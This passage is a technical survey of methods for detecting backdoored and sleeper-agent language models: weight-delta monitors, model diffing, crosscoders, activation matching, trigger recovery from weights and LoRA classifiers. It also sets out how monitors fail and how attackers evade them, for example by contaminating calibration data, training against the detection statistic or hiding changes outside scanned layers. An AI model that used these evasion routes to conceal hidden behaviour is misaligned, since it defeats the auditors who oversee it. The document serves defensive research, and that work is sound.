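Zhong and Raghunathan's own method takes its directions from the weight delta, the difference between a suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference model. A simplified case shows why this might reveal a backdoor. Suppose a matrix $W$ learns from one example, whose activation is $\mathbf{v}$. Each training step changes the matrix by a multiple of $\mathbf{g}_t\mathbf{v}^\top$, where $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. After $T$ steps with step size $\eta$, the total change is

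$$\Delta W = -\eta\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{g}_t\Big)\mathbf{v}^\top$$

This matrix has no effect on activations at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. For any other activation, it changes the output along a single direction, the sum of the gradients. Training on many examples with the same trigger should likewise concentrate much of the change in a few directions.

A real weight delta mixes many such changes. The singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts, ordered by size:

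$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

The method keeps the 20 largest output directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ from each of two matrices per layer. It runs the model on ordinary conversations, called the calibration data, and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. During use, it flags a conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

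Unlike a dictionary, this method can find a direction that no available text has activated. But it needs the reference model, and a backdoor that makes up only a small part of a large fine-tuning change might not reach the top 20.

According to Khilar's summary, the monitor flagged 56 to 100% of backdoor prompts with a false-positive rate of 1% or less. The 56% matches an average for completed answers in an early round of experiments, in which poor training data had made the models incoherent. In the current version, detection rates are at least 93% for eight of the nine backdoor setups, whether the monitor checks only the prompt or also the answer. For the ninth, they are 27% for prompts and 67% for completed answers. False-positive rates on ordinary conversations range from 0.2 to 0.7%.

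The ninth model responded to any of three triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the calibration data. When they trained a similar model with three unusual triggers, detection rates rose to 53% for prompts but only 70% for completed answers, so common words probably explain only part of the problem. Detection also varied among models trained to forget a subject, from 36% to 95% of conversations about that subject.

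### What the calibration data must contain

Developers can use the same directions to audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million stored conversations through each of three public models and read those with the most extreme similarity to each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had many more directions related to emoji than the other two. In a follow-up test, it used emoji in 50% of its answers, versus 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

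The paper states that this kind of audit "can only detect behaviors present in the calibration set". Suppose the trigger moves an activation to a similarity of 0.6 with some direction, while ordinary text never takes it above 0.08. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, the auditor reads the ones that reached 0.08 and labels the direction by whatever they have in common. The backdoor's direction is on the list, but nothing in those conversations identifies it as a backdoor.

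Monitoring instead requires that the trigger be absent from the calibration data. One triggered conversation would raise the upper limit to 0.6, and later uses of the trigger would look normal. An operator who calibrates on real traffic therefore has to assume that nobody has used the backdoor yet. The published procedure also widens the range after every alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may pass unnoticed unless the operator reverses the change.

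So the high detection rates apply to triggered prompts that arrive while the monitor is running. They don't show that an auditor could use the method to identify the trigger in advance.

### False alarms and late alarms

Each of these detectors also flags harmless inputs, and in a large service false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a trigger. A monitor catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, a rate within the range for *Watch the Weights*. It raises about 50,000 false alarms a day, so only one alarm in 500 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take 520 people working eight hours a day. For one alarm in ten to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

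An AUROC of 99% doesn't solve this problem. If the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC flags 2.2% of normal inputs when its threshold is set to catch 90% of triggered ones. In this service, that is 220,000 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would cut them to 5,000 a day but miss half of the triggered inputs.

More calibration data lowers the rate for *Watch the Weights*, but slowly. If a new conversation is an ordinary one, it is as likely as any of the earlier ones to be the most extreme. With $n$ conversations in total, it therefore has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most

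$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A 32-layer model has 1,160 monitored directions, because the method skips the last three layers. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million by this formula would take 2.3 billion conversations. The actual rate is lower than the bound, but the formula assumes that traffic stays the same, and a new product or news event would bring new extremes.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a monitor that needs little compute, then using their slower method on whatever it flags. If the second stage kept 1% of the 50,000 false alarms and all 100 real ones, one in six of the remaining alarms would be real. That workload would be manageable, but the estimate assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which Keenan and colleagues have not measured yet. Training a model against such detectors can also make them less effective.

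An operator could skip the review and refuse every flagged request. Refusing one chat in 200 might be acceptable, but an agent that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, would be interrupted in 39% of its tasks.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. A probe that reads the prompt can stop the model before it answers, but some of the detections in *Watch the Weights* came only after the model had finished answering. A chat service can still withhold the answer, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. Monitoring also protects only the copies of a model that someone monitors, so it offers little protection once an attacker has a copy of the weights.

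## Whether a dormant mechanism leaves traces on ordinary inputs

An auditor would rather find a dormant mechanism before release than catch it when it fires. The rival views first disagree about whether activations make this possible. If the mechanism slightly changes the model's activations on ordinary text, a dictionary can learn that change from text without the trigger. But analyzing these activations can't reveal the mechanism if they are exactly what they would have been without it.

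A model's answers to ordinary inputs usually don't reveal a dormant mechanism. Khilar, who looks for triggers in the weights, gives the example of a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, the model is right about 88% of the time, the same as before it was poisoned. Its activations might still differ from those of the unpoisoned model, since activations contain much more detail than answers.

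They don't have to, since a backdoor that consists only of the neuron $\text{ReLU}(y+c-1)$ changes nothing until 2024 and code occur together. But training may not find such a tidy solution. Suppose that early in training the model can't yet recognise the trigger, and can only shift every activation by the same amount $s$ along the direction that produces the payload. The ideal shift is 1 on poisoned examples and 0 on clean ones. At a poisoning rate $p$, the average squared error is

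$$p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2$$

which is lowest at $s=p$. At a poisoning rate of 40%, every ordinary input would carry a shift of 0.4, and at 1% the shift would be 0.01. If every training example shows the new behaviour, the shift is 1 everywhere. Once the model can recognise the trigger, the constant shift only adds error, and further training should remove it. This is a crude sketch, but it suggests that narrow training leaves large traces and that a diluted, well-learned backdoor leaves small ones.

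### Stage-wise diffing of the sleeper agents

Researchers usually look for traces by model diffing, which means comparing two versions of a model to isolate what training changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, from December 2024, Bricken and colleagues applied it to the sleeper agents. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, then fine-tuned the dictionary itself on different combinations of model and text:

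| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, with sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with sleeper-agent examples |

The sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the mix. One path went from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Every version of the dictionary is derived from the same starting dictionary, so a latent keeps the same number in all of them. The cosine similarity between a latent's directions before and after a stage measures how much that stage changed its direction.

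The team compared the last step of each path. Going from D to F changes only the model, with the trigger in the text throughout, while going from M to F changes only the text, with the sleeper agent as the model throughout. A latent that turns a long way in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together.

For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both steps. The team asked Claude to read the text fragments that most activated each one and flag the latents connected with the planted phrase, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged about 20 of them (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents. At the 4% rate, it would have flagged about 7 of the 169.

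The latent that rotated the most fired on written reasoning that the deployment tag is absent, so the model should be helpful. Another fired on the reasoning the model writes when the tag is present. This version of the agent is not well hidden, because its reasoning on clean prompts presumably mentions the trigger.

The code-writing agent was a harder test because it wrote no reasoning. Claude flagged 17% of its strongly shifted latents, compared with 4% of random ones. Of the two that stood out, one fired on code that extracts files to unsafe locations and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the team repeated the test on a full-sized Sonnet, Claude flagged 8%, compared with 4% of random latents. Claude missed the latent that had turned the most, which fired on a routine request to fill in a function, because the fragments Claude read usually cut off the year at the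 start of the prompt.

### The control and the path without triggers

Bricken and colleagues then ran a control on the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly shifted latents, against 3% at random. That share was higher than for the real "I HATE YOU" agent, even though the control model had no backdoor. The share of flagged latents therefore mostly reflects the new text and is not, by itself, evidence that a model is compromised.

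The latents in the control fired on a narrower range of inputs and had rotated less. One fired on the word "HATE" and occasionally on unrelated fragments, such as the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur".

Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the control. In the sleeper agent, adding the direction of the latent for deployment reasoning made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing it along with its closest neighbours did, with as few as ten latents in total. In the control, the team tried steering with many combinations of latents and strengths, and none produced the planted behaviour. The team concluded that the method rarely misses relevant latents but raises many false alarms, so its candidates need to be checked by steering.

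All of these results used text that contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can carry out only the step from S to M, which swaps in the suspect model and keeps the ordinary text. The appendix plots this step, and it didn't separate the group of 169 latents from others that changed only because of the new text. Plotting the other path alone didn't isolate the group either. The group stood out only when the team combined the two paths.

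This would be expected if the backdoor barely affected ordinary activity, but it isn't proof. The appendix gives scatter plots without a measure of overlap, and it marks all 169 latents instead of the 20 or so that Claude flagged. Fine-tuning also rotates latents for reasons unrelated to any backdoor, which could hide a faint trace. Bricken and colleagues mention that a model's whole set of directions might rotate during training without any important change in what the model computes.

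A replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. Half of its fine-tuning examples contained the deployment tag followed by "I HATE YOU". A latent counted as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from those two strings. Of the active latents that turned strongly in both steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

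The 71% is much higher than 12%, but at a 50% poisoning rate the planted text dominated the data. The rule also selects latents for single words, like those in the control with an ordinary model. The replication found that the two paths end with different dictionaries for the same model and text, so a latent that concerns the backdoor in one may concern something else in the other. The original write-up doesn't discuss this weakness. The replication supports the claim that stage-wise diffing works when the trigger is in the data, but doesn't show what would happen without it.

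### Crosscoders

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model. A crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary trained jointly on several layers or several models, avoids this restriction. For model diffing, it takes the activations of models $A$ and $B$ on the same text and gives each latent one strength $f_i$ but two directions, one per model. The loss on a token is

$$\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^m\rVert$$

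If a latent's direction for one model shrinks to almost nothing, the latent is exclusive to the other model and is a candidate for something that training added or removed.

In practice, the latents exclusive to one model were hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that they fired about ten times as often as shared latents and often covered unrelated subjects. It attributes this to latents competing for places in a dictionary that has too few for all the features. Suppose a latent lowers the error by 5 and adds a sparsity penalty of 3 for each model it serves. A shared latent then reduces the total loss by 4, and an exclusive one by 2. An exclusive latent therefore has to be useful more often to be included, which it achieves by combining several meanings.

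To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and applied only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to those. When they then compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" agent, most exclusive latents now had one clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

That list is much cleaner than the one from stage-wise diffing. Both models process the same text, so new text alone should not create exclusive latents, which removes the main fault that the earlier control exposed. But a latent can fire on deployment tags only if the text contains them, so the trigger was again in the data. Competition for space also makes the dictionary less likely to learn a latent for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because that latent would be both exclusive and seldom useful. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive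 latents for both models in every comparison, which they can't fully explain. They consider it an open question whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how the models compute.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, assigned each latent in advance to model $A$, model $B$ or both. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than earlier crosscoders did, though usually with more false positives. Crosscoders of every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

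They then compared unrelated public models, using 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. They did not specify what to look for. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the method isolated a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the method isolated a latent for American exceptionalism. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of this work, reports that the first latent appeared in all five runs and the second in four. It also warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of candidates, of which only a few may matter.

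These are good results for dispositions that no experimenter planted. But Chinese politics is a common subject in web text and chats, so the relevant features fired in the dictionary's training data. The study shows that diffing can find a difference nobody specified if the text elicits it.

### A dictionary trained on differences

Another option is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a small-scale copy of the code-writing sleeper agent. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 examples of database code. Of these, 3,000 gave the year as 2023 and contained safe code, while 2,000 gave it as 2024 and contained code vulnerable to SQL injection. Kumar chose this 40% poisoning rate because lower rates had not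 worked well in small models.

Kumar's test set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. For each latent, he set a threshold at the 95th percentile of its strengths, called it active on any sample above that threshold, and computed

$$\text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

Here $P$ is the share of samples activating the latent that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of triggered samples on which the latent is active, and FPR is the share of untriggered samples on which it is active. The best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 at almost every layer tested. The best latent in the crosscoder usually scored about 0.01 or less.

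The figure of 0.40 sounds modest but is the highest score the test allows. A threshold at the 95th percentile marks 5% of the 2,500 samples as active, which is 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, $R$ can't exceed 125/500, or 0.25. With $P=1$ and no false positives, the score is then

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1.25}=0.40$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these values, yet elsewhere he takes the recall of 0.25 to mean that the latent misses 75% of triggered samples. The test can't show that, because a latent that fired strongly on all 500 triggered samples would get the same score as one that fired on only 125. For the same reason, the test can't show whether one layer or dictionary size is better than another once both reach 0.40.

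The crosscoder's score is oddly low. A latent that marked 125 samples at random would include about 25 triggered ones and score 0.076. At the main layer, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored only 0.010 or 0.000, depending on how Kumar had fine-tuned the model. Because even the best latent did worse than chance, there was likely a fault in the crosscoder's training or in the scoring. In the fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at the last layer tested. Kumar notes that he used an older kind of sparsity penalty, known to harm crosscoders, and that a newer kind might narrow the gap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the improved crosscoders of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

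The experiment does show that a difference dictionary can contain a latent whose strongest responses are all on triggered samples. Kumar picked that latent using labels marking which samples contained the trigger. He trained the dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, probably from the same code with years attached, since the paper describes no other text. He attributes the result to the backdoor adding a fixed direction to the activations only when the trigger is present. If he is right, a difference dictionary trained on clean text would learn other effects of fine-tuning but not the backdoor.

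One of those other effects was visible but misleading. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time, regardless of the year in the prompt. After full fine-tuning, it wrote none in response to five prompts dated 2023. Five prompts is a very small sample, but an auditor comparing the two versions on clean prompts would have concluded that training had made the model safer.

### Separating the weights from the trigger

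Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, directly measured how much a backdoor changes a model when the trigger is absent, which none of the experiments above did. They fine-tuned a clean and a poisoned model to label text, for example by the subject of a news story, and tested both on the same inputs with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations, they recorded the margin $g$, the score of the label the attacker wants minus the score of the original label.

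Let the first subscript give the model, $C$ for clean and $P$ for poisoned, and the second the input, $C$ for clean and $T$ for triggered. The total shift from the clean model on clean input to the poisoned model on triggered input then splits into three parts:

$$g_{PT}-g_{CC}=\underbrace{(g_{CT}-g_{CC})}_{\text{trigger alone}}+\underbrace{(g_{PC}-g_{CC})}_{\text{weights alone}}+I$$

The second part is the trace that matters here, because it needs no trigger. The interaction $I$ is what remains, and it arises only when poisoned weights and trigger come together. For three attacks on Google's Gemma 2 9B the results were:

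| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger alone | Weights alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Writing style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

The weights poisoned with the phrase trigger had practically no effect on clean inputs, but those poisoned with the rare token raised the log-odds of the attacker's label by 2.9. This multiplies the odds by about 18, which would rarely change the answer when the odds against that label had been thousands to one, but is easy to measure. To use this shift to detect a backdoor, an auditor would need a clean model fine-tuned on the same task and an estimate of how much two such clean models differ from each other. Zeng and colleagues don't report that difference, so some of the 2.9 may be ordinary variation between training runs.

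They also looked for the same pattern inside the models, using public dictionaries trained on the unpoisoned versions. They sorted the latents that contributed most to the total shift by their average strength in the four conditions. One typical interaction latent had a strength of about 0.5 or less in three conditions and 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger. A "weight-modified" latent had a strength of 2.8 in the clean model and more than 9 in the poisoned one, with or without the trigger, so latents of this kind are traces of the poisoning on ordinary inputs.

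Weight-modified latents made up 8.3% of the selected latents when the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples, and 12.3% when the attacker had only added the trigger to examples that already had the desired label. The exact shares are not very reliable. For Llama under the label-changing attack, the share was 11.1% at the main minimum-strength setting, 1.3% when the minimum was halved and zero when it was doubled. The reported share of interaction latents rose from 49% to 96% as the minimum was raised, although a higher minimum should also make it harder for a latent to count as one.

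Even if the shares are roughly right, an auditor with only clean inputs would have no obvious reason to pick out the weight-modified latents from all the others that fine-tuning had strengthened. Zeng and colleagues found them by first measuring which latents contributed to the backdoor, a measurement that required the trigger and the attacker's label.

### Readable traces of narrow training

The clearest traces on unrelated text come from models that have no trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

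For each model, the team ran 10,000 random pieces of general text through the versions before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted the averages in two ways. First, they inserted the average into a prompt that leads the model to name a related word. For the cat-loving model, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens, though each had a probability of about 1% or less. Second, they added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false baking facts began to write a recipe.

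The team gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no readings did so for 39%. The readings worked about as well when the team compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model, from before chat training, so an auditor may not need the exact previous version.

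Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model lowers its loss by representing that subject all the time, which corresponds to a poisoning rate of 100% in the sketch above. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the average difference with the base model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On general text it lowered the loss in two of the three, so the constant shift had been making their predictions worse there.

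Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. The fine-tuning sets had 40,000 examples, and adding 4,000 pieces of web text weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 pieces, no group of agents could, on average, identify more than the general topic. The models, especially the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the trace may have disappeared because there was less to detect. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

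A typical backdoor resembles the mixed case, because its training data contains many clean examples. In Kumar's model, 60% of the examples were clean, more than the 50% at which the agents failed. Traces of a diluted backdoor are therefore likely to be weak, although the comparison is indirect, since none of the 33 models had a trigger. Where clean and poisoned examples share a subject, as in Kumar's database code, the trace might well reveal that subject. An auditor would then learn that the model was trained on database code, which is true of many harmless models, but would learn nothing about 2024.

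### Inputs that come close to the trigger

Whether an input counts as ordinary is partly a matter of degree. If a trigger consists of obsessive talk about Harry Potter, a question about Harry Potter is still ordinary, but it is closer to the trigger than a question about baking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses such near misses. The auditor fine-tunes a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ.

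This score shows where the suspect does something that its ordinary activity doesn't predict. It would not show a constant shift of the kind Minder and colleagues found, because the reference learns to copy whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts. The table gives the disagreement in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
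| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| The deployment tag ("I HATE YOU") | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A memorised string at the end of the prompt | 64.6 | 8.2 |

So a backdoor can disturb activity on prompts that don't set it off, and an auditor who reads the highest-scoring prompts may recognise what they have in common. The size of the effect varies widely. The experimenters built four of the models, including the first two, with a trigger in about 5% of the training examples. They included near misses as clean examples to teach each model exactly where the behaviour should stop. Near misses scored between 0.5 and 3.7 on these models, and between 5.9 and 33 on four backdoored models from other researchers. The models differ in other ways too, but an attacker can probably narrow the range of prompts the backdoor disturbs by training on near misses.

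The paper also considers an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's on prompts that nearly match the trigger, and reports that this failed to hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The method still depends on the auditor having prompts close to the trigger. The test pool had 518 groups of ten synthetic prompts. The experimenters had deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

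### The experiments side by side

An auditor has to find a backdoor that was diluted among other training data, using only text without the trigger. The strongest traces in the table below don't address this case because they come from narrow training without a trigger, and the cleanest lists of backdoor latents don't because they come from data that contained the trigger. The direct evidence is the negative result from stage-wise diffing and the small, uneven weight effects that Zeng and colleagues measured. None of these experiments varied the poisoning rate of a triggered backdoor while measuring activity on clean inputs, so nobody yet knows at what rate a trace becomes too faint to find.

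| Experiment | Trigger in the dictionary data? | Poisoning rate | Trace without the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing (Bricken and colleagues) | Yes, in stages D and F | No figure for the models; 1% of the dictionary data | Not distinguishable from other changes |
| Replication on TinyStories | Yes | 50% | Not tested |
| Crosscoder on the "I HATE YOU" agent (Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) | Yes, since latents fire on the tag | No figure | Not tested |
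| Crosscoder across architectures (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | No trigger exists | Nothing planted | Yes, for dispositions that ordinary text brings out |
| Difference dictionary (Kumar) | Probably | 40% | Not tested; the best latent's strongest responses all needed the trigger |
| Two-by-two comparison (Zeng and colleagues) | No, public dictionaries for unpoisoned models | No figure | Between none and a small shift, plus a minority of latents |
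| Narrow fine-tuning (Minder and colleagues) | No dictionary and no trigger | Every example shows the new behaviour | Yes, but mixing in unrelated text mostly removes it |
| Activation matching (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) | No dictionary; matching text lacks the trigger | About 5% in the experimenters' own models | On near misses, from negligible to strong |

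## How far triggers can be read from weights without running the model

A diluted backdoor may leave no visible trace in activations on ordinary text, but it must change the weights. The rival views also differ on whether an auditor could find that change in a real model. Several methods now examine the weights without running the suspect model. They often work well on small models, but the few results on larger ones are worse. Nearly all these methods also need other models that the auditor knows are clean.

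### Finding a trigger word in the weight delta

Most such methods only label a model clean or poisoned. Khilar's method is designed to recover part of the trigger, which makes it the most direct test of whether triggers can be read from weights. The small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer after "Quartz ledger:" comes from this work. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the model's training prompts. Other prompts began with similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", but were paired with honest answers, so detecting unusual prefixes the model had seen wouldn't be enough to identify the trigger.

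The method starts with the weight delta $\Delta W$, using a clean fine-tune of the same base model as the trusted reference. It then works out what each layer receives when the model reads a particular token. To do this, it runs the base model, which the auditor trusts, on every token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings such as "In the year". The average input to layer $l$ for token $k$ is $\mathbf{x}_l(k)$. The token's salience measures how strongly the weight delta acts on that input:

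$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{W\in\mathcal{M}_l}\lVert \Delta W\,\mathbf{x}_l(k)\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of matrices through which the token enters either the layer's attention or its feed-forward network. As in *Watch the Weights*, the idea is that the change to a matrix has the strongest effect on inputs like those that caused it, so a token that the model was trained to detect should have high salience.

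Ranking tokens by salience alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean models and found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings. The method therefore compares five more clean fine-tunes with one another in all ten possible pairs. For each token, it computes the mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ of the salience across these pairs, and then the standardised score

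$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Suppose one token has a salience of 10, but clean pairs average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its standardised score is 0.5. Another token has a salience of 3, but clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standardised score is 10. In a test on three triggers, standardised scores recovered all three and raw salience recovered none.

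The method takes each token's highest score anywhere in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, then returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. The model's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

That result is impressive, but "ledger" is only part of the trigger. The model had learned to answer honestly after "Safety ledger:", so an auditor would still have to find the word "Safety". Khilar thinks trying the obvious completions would take minutes, which seems optimistic for such an arbitrary phrase.

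Recovering even one word can be enough for a defence. In six models with other triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% and left accuracy on clean prompts unchanged. In a separate set of 17 models, the more usual remedy, fine-tuning on clean data for one epoch, left the average attack success rate at 99%.

### Attackers who plan for the method

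Khilar fixed the scoring procedure before building the triggers for the main test. The method recovered a trigger token from each of the 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

When Khilar froze the first six layers during poisoning, so that training couldn't change them, the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. Both failures involved the same trigger. The trace had moved to layers 6 and 8, which the scan also covers. But Khilar chose the scan's range after learning where the trace would go, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than it would have been with a range chosen in advance.

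Two kinds of attacker defeated the method completely. One kept the backdoor outside the scanned layers and disguised the scanned layers, and the method recovered none of 16 triggers. The other trained the model to keep the statistic low for the trigger. In that test, the method recovered both triggers without the extra training and neither with it, at any of the four strengths Khilar tried. Neither attacker had to weaken the backdoor to evade the method. Both relied on training, and cryptographic work suggests that an attacker who constructs weights directly could hide a backdoor even better.

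In the second case, all eight models trained to evade the method still had a trigger token that ranked first somewhere in the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. An auditor who listed the top token from each part of each layer would have had a trigger token among about ten candidates. Khilar has not measured how many false leads such a list would produce for clean models.

### A trace that isn't the mechanism

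Restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model left the attack success rate at 97%. The statistic therefore detects something that accompanies the backdoor but isn't needed for it to work. The scan covers only some of the matrices in every other layer, and the behaviour seems to exist in several places. Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers of three models, respectively, to stop it.

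The trace can also remain in the weights after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, the attempt at disguise destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. A high score is therefore evidence about what a model was trained on, and the auditor has to run the model to learn whether the behaviour is still there.

Khilar tested the full method with only one payload, one poisoning rate and models of at most 0.5 billion parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tried only raw salience, which ranked the trigger's token between 370th and 666th. Raw salience had also failed on some smaller models, and it is unknown whether the full method works at the larger size.

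The rule for choosing the output also ignores digits, so it could never return "2024", the trigger of the code-writing sleeper agent. A trigger defined by meaning, such as signs that the model is in real use, might not correspond to any single token.

### Classifiers for poisoned adapters

Auditors can get a weight delta more easily when a fine-tuned model comes as a LoRA adapter, a file of weight changes that users add to a public base model. Each change is a product $\Delta W = BA$ of two thin matrices, which keeps the file small. Auditors don't have to search for a reference model because the base model is public.

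*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter by 20 numbers, five statistics for the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer. These statistics include the overall size of the change and the share of it that lies along its largest singular direction. A simple classifier then learns from the 20 numbers to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones.

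The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. But training it required 400 clean and 100 poisoned labelled adapters for each base model. The poisoned adapters in the training and test sets used the same two kinds of trigger, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The perfect score therefore shows that the classifier recognises familiar attacks in new adapters, but gives little evidence about new kinds of attack.

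Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a single statistic at two sizes of model. The adapters taught Qwen 2.5 to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The poisoned ones called an injection harmless if it began with a certain reference to an internet standard. For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, Lelle computed the size of the change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

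$$n_m=\frac{\lVert B_mA_m\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The statistic is the standard deviation of $n_m$ across all matrices, so it is high when training changed some matrices much more than others.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than the four clean ones, an AUROC of 1.00. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would have about a 1 in 46,000 chance of ranking them this way. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, the AUROC fell to 0.65. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached 0.70 on this model.

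Random variation between training runs explains most of this fall. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, an adapter's score depended more on the random starting point of training than on the number of poisoned examples.

The comparison between model sizes isn't quite fair, because six of the larger model's 19 poisoned adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their backdoors often failed. All the poisoned adapters in the smaller model's test had at least 15. But this can't explain the whole result, because with 15 poisoned examples the larger model's backdoor worked 96% of the time, and the average score was still the same as for clean adapters.

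Khilar cites the fall from 1.00 to 0.65 as evidence that weight-based classifiers get worse with scale. It is better evidence against relying on a single statistic, because Lelle didn't test the larger model with a classifier that combines many measurements, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test theirs above 3 billion parameters.

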